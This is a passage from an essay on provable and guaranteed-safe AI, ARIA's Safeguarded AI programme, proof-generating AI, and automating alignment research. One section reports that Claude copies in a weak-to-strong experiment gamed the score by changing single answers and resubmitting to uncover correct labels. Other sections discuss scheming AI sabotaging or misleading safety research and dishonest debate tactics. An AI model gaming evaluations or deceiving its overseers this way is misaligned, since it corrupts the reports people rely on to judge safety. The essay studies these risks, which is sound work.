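Then somebody opens a window in January, so *w* becomes −3 and the room falls to 17 degrees. The theorem is still true, because it only covers disturbances of up to 2 degrees. The designers could allow for disturbances of up to 3 degrees, but then they could prove only that the room stays between 17 and 23. If the heater leaks carbon monoxide, no proof about temperature would reveal it, because the specification doesn't include carbon monoxide.

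### Provable security in cryptography

Cryptographers have decades of experience with theorems of this kind. Luke Muehlhauser drew on that experience in MIRI's 2013 *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. His main example was an encryption scheme that Michael Rabin published in 1979, with a proof that anyone who could break it could also find the prime factors of a large number.

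In Rabin's scheme, the sender writes the message as a number, squares it, and sends the remainder after dividing by *n*. Take *n* = 77, which is far too small for real use. The message 10 becomes 23, because 100 leaves a remainder of 23. But 32² = 1,024 also leaves 23, so 77 must divide

32² − 10² = (32 − 10)(32 + 10) = 22 × 42.

Neither 22 nor 42 is a multiple of 77, so each must contain one of the prime factors of 77. The largest number that divides both 22 and 77 is 11, and 77 = 7 × 11.

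Suppose somebody has a method for breaking the scheme. We can encrypt 10 and give the method the result, 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave a remainder of 23 (10, 32, 45 and 67), and the method's answer can't depend on which of them we started with. If it returns 32 or 45, we can factor 77. If it returns 10 or 67, we try again with another number. Breaking the scheme is therefore at least as hard as factoring.

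People called such schemes "provably secure", a term Muehlhauser thought misleading. Rabin's proof assumes that factoring large numbers is hard, which nobody has proved. The formal requirements may also leave out something an attacker can do. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker might trick the owner of the secret primes into decrypting a number of the attacker's choice. The attacker could then use the owner's answer in place of the code-breaking method's output in Rabin's proof, and calculate the primes. Other attackers have used the error messages a system returns, or measured how much power a computer draws while it decrypts.

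Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a new kind of digital signature with a proof of its security. Two years later another group showed that the signature scheme was easy to break. The error was in a four-page proof that nobody had checked carefully enough.

Muehlhauser concluded that proofs give more confidence than people could otherwise have, but never certainty. He expected the specification to be harder to write for a benevolent AI than for a cipher, since it involves philosophy, which he thought people were notoriously bad at. Still, he summed up MIRI's view of such an AI by saying that "if we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work". His examples don't support that view, since they show that proofs can fail, and plenty of unproved systems work well. MIRI's view also depends on the belief that a machine much smarter than its makers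 would find and use any gap they left.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes making safety arguments for AI in the same way as for the heater. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers to have warned about losing control of AI. The proposal adds a verifier to the world model and the specification. The verifier searches for a proof that the AI, or a particular plan it has produced, meets the specification, or at least for an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Nothing the AI produces takes effect until the verifier approves it, so people don't need to understand how the AI works.

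Engineers need the world model because most harm happens outside the computer. Without one, they can prove only which outputs follow from which inputs. For example, they can prove that a program never orders more than 50 milligrams of a drug, but not that the patient will be safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. World models range from none, through simulators nobody can inspect and causal models that experts have fully checked, to models derived from the laws of physics. Specifications range from none to one that covers everything people might want in every situation. Verifiers range from informal testing to proofs short enough for a person to read.

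Human behaviour is especially hard to model, because a model of people that was both accurate and understandable would amount to a general AI. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing things people might do and requiring the system to be safe whichever they choose, much as the heater is safe for every *w* between −2 and 2. But a cautious list can rule out nearly everything. For example, no moving car is provably safe if any pedestrian might jump in front of it at any moment.

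A world model can also be wrong. If the chance of this is at most ε in each step, a system that is provably safe according to the model will stay safe for *n* steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose the heater's model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong in any hour. The guarantee then has a 99.8% chance of holding for a day, but only about a 42% chance of holding for a year. To raise the chance for a year to 99%, the hourly chance of error would have to fall to about 1 in 870,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time, watching for signs that the model has failed, and switching to a simpler backup if it has. The backup is needed because switching off a controller can be dangerous, as it would be in a moving car.

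Proponents of provably sound designs have an answer for people who think the world is too complicated to model. They argue that AI is dangerous mainly because it might carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, an accurate world model must be possible. But finding one plan that works is easier than proving that other plans are harmless. A burglar needs to find only one unlocked window, while the owner has to know about all of them, and an AI could likewise succeed with a model far too patchy for such a proof.

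They also answer, more convincingly, that any method of making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least puts those beliefs in writing, where regulators and the public can dispute them.

### Machines that refuse unproved programs

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) had already made a broader proposal, based on the proof-carrying code that George Necula proposed in the 1990s. In proof-carrying code, a programmer supplies a program with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro want chips, drones, laboratory machines and the factories that make them to execute only programs and instructions that come with such a proof.

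Tegmark and Omohundro argue that even a superintelligence can't do what is provably impossible, and that their proposal is the only path to general AI that people can be sure of controlling. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it, and spread it with drones. Under the proposal, the design software, the drones and the machine that makes the DNA would each block the attack.

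The proposal relies on proofs being much harder to find than to check. People can write a proof checker in a few hundred lines of code, examine every line, and leave the search to an AI they don't trust.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most programs powerful enough to need such proofs won't be neural networks, whose inner workings seem too messy. Neural networks would discover useful methods, and other AI tools would turn them into ordinary code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this conversion as a priority but notes that it would preserve only part of what a network can do. Similarly, a physicist can usually write down a method for steering a rocket, but not the one their brain uses to recognise their mother. The Alignment Research Center's trouble with a network of 432 parameters suggests that converting a large network is still a long way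 off.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson, who criticised both proposals in 2024, argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. His example was the rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to show that the landing software was free of certain faults, but this didn't rule out a defective transistor or a failed landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

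Dickson thought the most serious dangers from AI were much harder to model than a landing. To predict precisely what a new virus would do to someone, he said, we would have to simulate the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. We would also need to measure the state of the body at the start. Scientists at Google mapped a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain would need about a million times as much.

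He expected AI to help people find proofs, but saw much less evidence that it would soon help them build such models. He also asked how anyone could tell that the machine in front of them was the one described in the proof and had no hidden changes to its wiring. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all.

One commenter thought Dickson had criticised a harder task than anyone had proposed. Omohundro gave a similar answer to another critic. He said that he and Tegmark meant for a biosafety board to list the permitted DNA sequences and for the machine to make only those, not to work out which DNA was safe. Programmers can specify this check exactly, since the machine only has to compare two strings of letters.

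This is a much better proposal, but it is narrower than the original ones. In the terrorist scenario, Tegmark and Omohundro described design software that would produce only what was provably safe for humans. Dalrymple and colleagues included an AI that would use a model of how molecules cause disease to verify whether a sequence's risk was below a set limit. Dickson's objection applies to both of these earlier proposals. With a list, the board has to judge the biology, and a researcher with a new sequence has to wait for its decision.

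Special hardware could also help show that the proof describes the right machine. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that can prove it is running an approved program, and Dalrymple and colleagues mention sensors that erase their secret keys if someone tampers with them. People would still have to trust the hardware's maker or inspect the hardware themselves.

Omohundro also argued that critics had the logic backwards. He claimed that a complex system without a proof is probably unsafe and that powerful AI will find its weaknesses, not that proof makes safety easy. Even if he is right, this shows only that people need proofs, not that they can get them. If Dickson is also right, nobody can safely build powerful AI.

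### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI. In *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023), David Dalrymple, the software engineer who set up the programme, thought people could use a general AI to develop solutions to ambitious tasks and then prove things about the solutions. He never promised a proof that the AI itself was safe, and granted that this might be impossible. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he compared unsafe AI to uranium, which people can use if they put it in a suitable containment vessel.

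*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposed a system called a gatekeeper. Experts would work with AI to write a mathematical model of something such as an electricity grid, and a specification of what must not happen to it. A training process would turn a powerful AI into a controller designed to be easy to verify. Another AI would look for a proof that the controller met the specification, and a simple program would check the proof before anyone switched the controller on.

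One sample specification required the controller to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. A controller that did nothing would satisfy this, so the plan also had to specify what counted as success.

The programme was meant to answer objections that nobody could specify safety in the real world, that systems with proofs couldn't compete with ordinary AI, and that nobody would use them. Dalrymple's larger hope was that rival developers might all agree to use the method if it could make the world safe from rogue AI in less than 15 years and, in the meantime, deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

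In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme meant to train such controllers, for which it had set aside £18 million. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the programme was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. He had also told colleagues that they would more likely than not have rejected every team that applied.

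ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as power grids and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available. The existing projects, including one on the supply of medicines, were to run to their planned end.

Dalrymple gave up the directorship in spring 2026. *Term-limited by design* (ARIA, 2026) presents this as a normal handover after almost three years, since ARIA's directors usually serve for three. ARIA still lists him as a technical advisor. His successor is Nora Ammann, the essayist who had asked what should count as evidence in alignment and who had helped run the programme from the start.

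In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann moved the £18 million to software tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs. She thought a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and set the programme the aim of helping society withstand powerful AI. The programme is due to end in 2027.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because formal methods have already worked there. Ammann cites an American military programme in which verified software, including an operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter with people on board. But verification was laborious, and the work grew quickly with the size of the program. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* is about whether AI can make such proofs practical for software that industry relies on. ARIA is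 paying eight projects £22 million to find out. In its call for proposals, it asks for proofs under clearly stated assumptions about what attackers can do, and a separate team will try to break the results.

ARIA changed course because AI advanced quickly and an international agreement became unlikely, not because anyone had shown that gatekeepers can't work. But by cancelling the training work, it gave up its main test of whether a provably safe controller could outperform an ordinary one. Although the new projects may show that AI can prove a firewall correct, they won't show whether anyone can write a specification for a general AI.

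### What cheaper proofs change

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to take over what they considered the two really hard steps in their plan, writing verified code and proving it correct. An OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in Metamath, a library of computer-checked mathematics, in 2020, and one from Meta proved 82.6% two years later. AI has since become much better at writing such proofs. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., 2025) describes a system that works at the level of mathematical olympiads, competitions for gifted school students. By 2026 AI models had also begun to settle open research problems.

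Computer-checkable proofs largely remove one of Muehlhauser's three worries, that a proof may contain an unnoticed mistake. A checker would have rejected the faulty proof about digital signatures, for example. If AI can write such proofs quickly, the labour that limited earlier work on verified software may no longer be the main obstacle.

In mathematics, however, an AI can start from a theorem that somebody has already stated. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line: if *n* is a whole number greater than 2, no positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z* satisfy

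*x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ.

A reader doesn't need to read the proof to confirm that a computer has checked this exact statement. Nobody has a comparably clear definition of harm. Even if a computer checked every step of the proof for the power-grid controller, the result would still depend on how the programmers had defined "harmed" in the specification and on whether their model of the grid was right. The proof for the heater took only one line, and finding it faster would not have solved the problem of the open window.

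Ammann draws a similar conclusion. As AI produces more of the proofs, people have to trust the specifications and assumptions, so they need to understand and check those most of all. Her programme is paying for tools that help people do this, for instance by showing them unexpected cases that a specification allows.

Fast proofs can help with that too. If it takes minutes to find out what follows from a specification, people can try many versions and see what each permits. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest asking AI for cases in which two proposed specifications give different answers. People would then have to decide which answer they wanted in a specific case, which is easier than judging a page of logic. This could make specifications much better, but it wouldn't show that any of them was complete.

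### Safe in the long run

Some theorists are looking for guarantees that don't need a model of the whole world. Resolution, a non-profit research organisation founded in June 2026 as Sequent, brings together researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn. It hopes to raise an initial $100–150 million and to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its founders would ideally like to prove that a superintelligence is safe before anyone builds it, but they expect to settle for much less. Their stated aim is "higher confidence", meaning principled reasons to believe that a model that behaves well where people can watch it will also behave well where they can't.

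Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast why he doesn't take this for granted. At Google DeepMind he worked on a model called Sparrow, which had learned to avoid racist remarks when it answered factual questions. When the team then trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

One thing Resolution hopes to prove is an asymptotic guarantee. This is a theorem that a method of training brings the chance of unsafe behaviour below any limit people choose, provided that they make quantities such as the amount of data and the training time large enough. Suppose that after *N* rounds of training the failure rate is at most

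*C* / √*N*,

where *C* is some fixed number. However large *C* is, the limit shrinks towards zero as *N* grows. But if *C* is 1, it takes 10,000 rounds to get the limit down to 1%, and if *C* is 1,000, it takes 10 billion. A theorem that establishes only that some such *C* exists gives developers no way of knowing whether they have trained for long enough. A heater with an asymptotic guarantee would keep the room warm eventually, though perhaps not this winter.

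Theorists have proved guarantees of this kind for some simpler learning methods, but not for neural networks or for anything else that might plausibly become a general AI. Resolution will make assumptions about how training goes and prove that a method is safe if they hold, rather than try to prove guarantees for neural networks themselves. It will then try to bring real training as close to the assumptions as possible. The founders accept that the assumptions may never hold exactly and call their future proofs "toy", so they also plan to test the results by experiment.

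For debate between AI systems, such assumptions have to cover the result of training. A theorist might prove that honesty is the best strategy for both systems, but developers would also need to know that training leads the systems to that strategy. Otherwise, the proof would not show that the trained systems are safe.

Honesty may not be the best strategy in a debate. While Irving was at OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran experiments in which people debated physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. She found several dishonest tactics and changed the rules to defeat them, but one remained, which researchers call an obfuscated argument. A debater could give a long, complicated argument for a false answer in which neither side could find the mistake. If the argument has 100 independent steps and each seems 99% certain, there is a 63% chance that at least one is wrong, but an opponent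 who can't say which one looks unconvincing. Irving says that researchers have no good solution, and that nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that any of the methods in use for supervising stronger AI will keep working.

Resolution is therefore starting without the kind of theorem it wants. But the founders would also count it as useful to prove that a method fails. Irving hopes to be able to show AI companies an obstacle, together with one method that overcomes it and another that doesn't, and leave them to try the better one on their own models. That would be much less than a guarantee, though it is something a company could use. (How far AI can speed up this research is a separate question.)

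### Comparing the kinds of assurance

The table orders the kinds of assurance roughly by how much someone deciding today whether to release a system would learn from each, if its assumptions held.

| Kind of assurance | What it assumes | What it delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that needs no world model | The specification is right and the computer runs the program correctly | The program never breaks the specification, whatever happens outside |
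| Formal guarantee with a world model | The model also covers everything outside that matters | The system never breaks the specification, or does so with at most a stated probability |
| Security proof like Rabin's | A certain problem is hard, and attackers can do only what the proof allows for | Breaking the system is at least as hard as solving the problem |
| Mechanistic estimate | The parts of the system that nobody has examined contain no hidden connections | An estimated failure rate, even for events too rare to see in tests |
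| Statistical guarantee | Later cases resemble the trials | A limit on the failure rate, with a stated confidence |
| Asymptotic guarantee | Training meets the theorem's conditions and goes on for long enough | A failure rate that eventually falls below any chosen limit |
| Search for failures by expert testers | The testers are as resourceful as later attackers | A list of faults to repair, but no limit on the others |

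Dalrymple and colleagues would rank asymptotic methods higher. They place a test that would eventually reach every possible input above any fixed set of tests in their ranking of verifiers, but they don't consider it strong enough unless testers can also calculate how much remains to be covered. Asymptotic guarantees are also more useful to someone choosing how to train a future system than to someone deciding whether to release a finished one.

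Ranking the methods by how easily developers of general AI can use them now would almost reverse the order. Any company can hire expert testers, but nobody can supply the world model and specification needed for a formal guarantee about everything a general AI might do. Developers can still use proofs for smaller parts of the problem. For example, they might prove that the software around a model lets it send messages only to approved addresses. They would still need tests and estimates to judge what the model might write in those messages and what the recipients might do.

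## Does AI that can prove theorems change what counts as progress?

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large grid of unit squares, most points have four others at that distance, which makes about 2*n* pairs. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size gives more pairs, because most points in the original grid have 12 others at a distance of exactly 5, four along the grid lines and eight at the corners of triangles with sides 3, 4 and 5. In the smaller grid those distances become 1, which makes about 6*n* pairs. By choosing the distance more cleverly, Erdős made the number grow slightly faster than *n*. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. For any fixed δ above zero, he expected the number of pairs to stay below *n*¹⁺ᵟ once *n* was large enough.

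OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's construction gives at least *n*¹⁺ᵟ pairs for some fixed positive δ. A mathematician at Princeton then showed that δ could be 0.014.

In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function is either a negative even number or has a real part of ½. These zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) also reports that OpenAI had solved another of the field's most prestigious problems, about the Navier–Stokes equations, in September.

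In each case, people had stated the question precisely long before an AI worked on it. Erdős had offered $500 for either a proof or a disproof, so everyone knew what would count as an answer. Theorists of the control problem rarely have a question that precise to give an AI.

### What the checkers could not check

Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after four checks. Programs could confirm that the code compiled, that it proved exactly the statement in Lean's mathematical library, and that every step was valid. But people had to check that the library's statement was really the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had already done. A proof that a machine is corrigible would need the same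 human check, but no library contains an agreed definition of "corrigible".

People also don't yet understand the Riemann proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and notes that the checks don't explain the argument. If a theorem showed that a system met the right specification, developers could rely on it without understanding the proof. But when the aim is deconfusion, a proof that nobody can follow leaves people as confused as before.

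Mathematicians raised the same issue about Erdős's problem in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues, 2026). Thomas Bloom asks of any AI proof whether people have learned something new from it, and here his answer is a qualified yes. The disproof showed that number theory is more useful in geometry than people had suspected, but it introduced no powerful new geometric tools. Timothy Gowers at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening adjusting his view of the world, and was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample. He could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky, but he thought a proof would have needed a major new idea.

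If AI can now find proofs quickly, the difficulty of a proof also becomes a weaker measure of the quality of theoretical research. Open Philanthropy used this kind of measure in 2016, when it asked its outside reviewers how long someone else would need to get results similar to MIRI's. An AI could probably have filled the gaps in the paper on slow computations, but it probably could not have settled whether the paper's question was worth asking.

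In 2014, Bostrom imagined that an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis might turn the solar system into computing material for the job. Eliezer Yudkowsky called the real proof the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams thinks Yudkowsky may be right, but also that the ability to prove such theorems may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. Either way, the proof is evidence about how capable AI has become, but it doesn't help anyone control an AI like the one Bostrom imagined.

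### Two filters

Resolution nevertheless expects theory to become more useful as AI does more of the research. Its founders think the key to automation is telling real progress from apparent progress, and theory gives them a way to do this besides experiment. They write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" and that a rough proof is worth hundreds.

Suppose that AI systems propose 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are good, and that an experiment passes nine in ten of the good ideas and one in ten of the bad ones. About 9 good ideas and 99 bad ones survive, so 8% of the survivors are good. If trying to prove something about each survivor is an equally accurate test, and its errors are independent of the experiment's, about 8 good ideas and 10 bad ones remain. Then 45% are good, and people have 18 ideas to study instead of 108.

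The gain depends on the filters making different mistakes. If an experiment and a theorem both use the same wrong definition of honesty, a bad idea that passes one will probably pass the other. In the worst case, all 99 bad ideas also pass the second filter, and the share of good ones stays at about 8%.

Resolution's founders acknowledge that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. People learn the skill through long experience and close mentoring, and the founders say AI systems certainly can't yet match the best human researchers at it. They plan to have experienced researchers direct the work and to collect data on those researchers' choices, hoping that models will learn from them. They expect to work more like programmers building a large project with AI than like OpenAI, which let its model run unaided on well-defined problems. Even so, they are not confident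 that automation will work in time.

### Errors that reviewers would miss

The founders refer readers to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) for the reasons for doubt. Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau co-wrote that paper and also helped found Resolution, so the warning comes partly from people who are betting on automation.

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps people judge whether the next is safe. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden aim). They assume that the AIs doing the research aren't scheming either. They also set aside the case in which nobody finds a way to align the next AI and everyone knows this. They worry that people might end up with a convincing but wrong assessment.

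The argument starts from a distinction between crisp tasks, such as proving a stated theorem, which have clear criteria of success, and fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. People do some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as recognising a bus in a picture. The dangerous fuzzy tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and a safety assessment requires doing at least two of them.

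Researchers have to decide what the evidence shows. They can't release a possibly dangerous AI to see whether it does harm, so they use substitutes such as honesty tests and then judge how much these reveal about the AI's behaviour elsewhere.

The other is combining the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each providing some evidence that the next AI isn't scheming. To put numbers on this, suppose people begin with a 50% chance that it is scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, so the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose that all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, and that there is still a 10% chance that this theory is false and the papers are worthless. The chance of scheming is then about

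0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0.1% ≈ 5%,

which is 50 times as high, even though nobody made a mistake in any of the papers.

Human researchers make both kinds of error too. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI researchers' errors would be harder to find. Training rewards work that people approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that people miss. Some errors will be unlike human ones. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. Copies of one model share its blind spots, and they can produce more papers than anyone can review carefully. AI researchers may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow.

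Most sciences recover from bad judgement because later results expose it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not get a second chance, because people might release a dangerous AI because of a mistaken assessment. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that AI systems doing alignment research must do the fuzzy tasks well the first time, and that training them on people's approval won't achieve this.

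They see two other ways to train them. Developers could train an AI on an easier task, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that it also learns to design a test that reveals whether a model is honest. But if people can't judge the harder task, they can't confirm that the skill carried over. Developers could also break a hard judgement into parts that people can check, as in debate. But some parts will still call for disputed judgements, and existing methods have no good way to recombine probabilities that depend on one another.

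The paper makes a good case that this could happen, but doesn't estimate how often it would. The risk it describes in training on approval also applies to theorems. If people reward an AI for theorems that seem important to them, it may learn to choose definitions that merely look right, and a proof checker will accept those too.

### Checking the work or the worker

Carlsmith gives a longer list of ways automation could fail. The AI might scheme and sabotage the research, or deliberately do it badly. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to give feedback. Developers might not bother with the tedious work of fitting an AI to the task. Or they might get AIs that are good at research and then give them too little time or computing power. He looks most closely at the possibility that people can't evaluate what the AI produces. It may cheat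 on whatever test they use, or they may not know how to judge its work.

People can check the output or the process that produced it. Someone who wants to know whether a physics textbook is accurate can check its claims or find out who wrote it and how. In practice, most evaluation does both, and Carlsmith thinks that evidence about the process becomes more important as people get worse at judging the output.

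The Riemann proof is an extreme case of checking the output, because nobody had to trust Claude. The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof so that malicious code in the original couldn't interfere with them. Output checks like these are the better safeguard wherever they are possible, because they work even if the AI is trying to deceive.

When an AI proposes a new definition of corrigibility, people check it mostly by reading it and arguing about it. They check a colleague's definition the same way, but they usually have good evidence that the colleague was trying to get it right. To get similar evidence about an AI, they would have to run experiments on it or examine its inner workings, and use its behavior on work they can judge to predict its behavior on work they can't. Bowkis and colleagues' objection applies here too, because people can't directly confirm such a prediction.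 A scheming AI could also mislead the people running the experiments.

Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research first and using it to improve both kinds of check before relying on AI for conceptual work. He also expects some help from companies that want AI to plan strategies or cure cancer, because they need to evaluate such work too, although their solutions may arrive too late. He has found AI useful for thinking through conceptual questions and considers it better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates.

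Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful about starting with experiments, because they think even tasks that look crisp require judgement. An AI that tests another model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviour to look for, what situations to create and how to interpret the results. Carlsmith's order of work could succeed if people can catch most mistakes in these decisions. Otherwise, the mistakes would carry over into the tools meant for checking the conceptual work.

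### With a score and without one

Anthropic tried automated research on a problem with a clear score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it, as people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

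(result − weak model's result) / (best result − weak model's result).

The "best result" is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the best result is 80%, a method that gets 70% scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the task of predicting which of two chat replies people prefer, and closed 23% of the performance gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total, and closed 97% of it at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison isn't quite even, because the copies worked for more hours and could submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked.

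They also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had foreseen. For example, they changed a single answer, resubmitted the whole set and checked whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer. The best method also worked on new mathematics and coding tasks, but another that the researchers tried worked only on the mathematics. When the researchers applied one of the leading methods to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good measures. Theorists already face this problem when they try to find the right definition.

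*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) extended this approach to ten failures for which tests already exist and compared the AI with 28 people who had each published on the failure in question. It cautions that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied research of that kind in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two papers submitted to a leading conference but not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the kind of data a model is given. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 for its own use of the model and separate funds for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the result.

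The agents did all the engineering without help. They repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the original authors found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. But the agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had tested their best ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal existed, which its reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy.

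The agents' own AI reviewer had noticed many of the same weaknesses and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started over, although both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. But they faked no results and reported that their hypotheses had failed. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, most of the same problems appeared.

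Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. Stronger models have come out since. The result is therefore better evidence of how agents failed in mid-2026 than of what AI can't do.

The contrast with Anthropic's experiment fits the view that AI does much better research when it has a score to improve. Selection may be part of the reason. OpenAI tried its model on a whole collection of Erdős's problems, and could tolerate many failures because people can check a proof. Kirgis and colleagues needed an expert to study each paper in depth, so they couldn't generate a thousand and keep the best.

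Neither experiment tested conceptual research. In both, people had supplied the question, and the agents could run experiments to find out whether an idea worked. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that chose its own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers' novelty low, and the study identifies formulating questions that matter as the task on which such agents most need to improve. Conceptual work might be harder still because no experiment would show an agent that its definition was wrong, although the agent couldn't spoil the work by choosing too small a dataset.

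Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing an AI's research ability on problems that people solved after its training data ends. For theoretical work on control, someone could tell an AI what people wanted from probabilities for unproved statements and see whether it came up with a definition as good as logical induction. Logical induction is almost certainly in current models' training data, so the test would need a newer definition, and experts would first have to agree that it was a good one.
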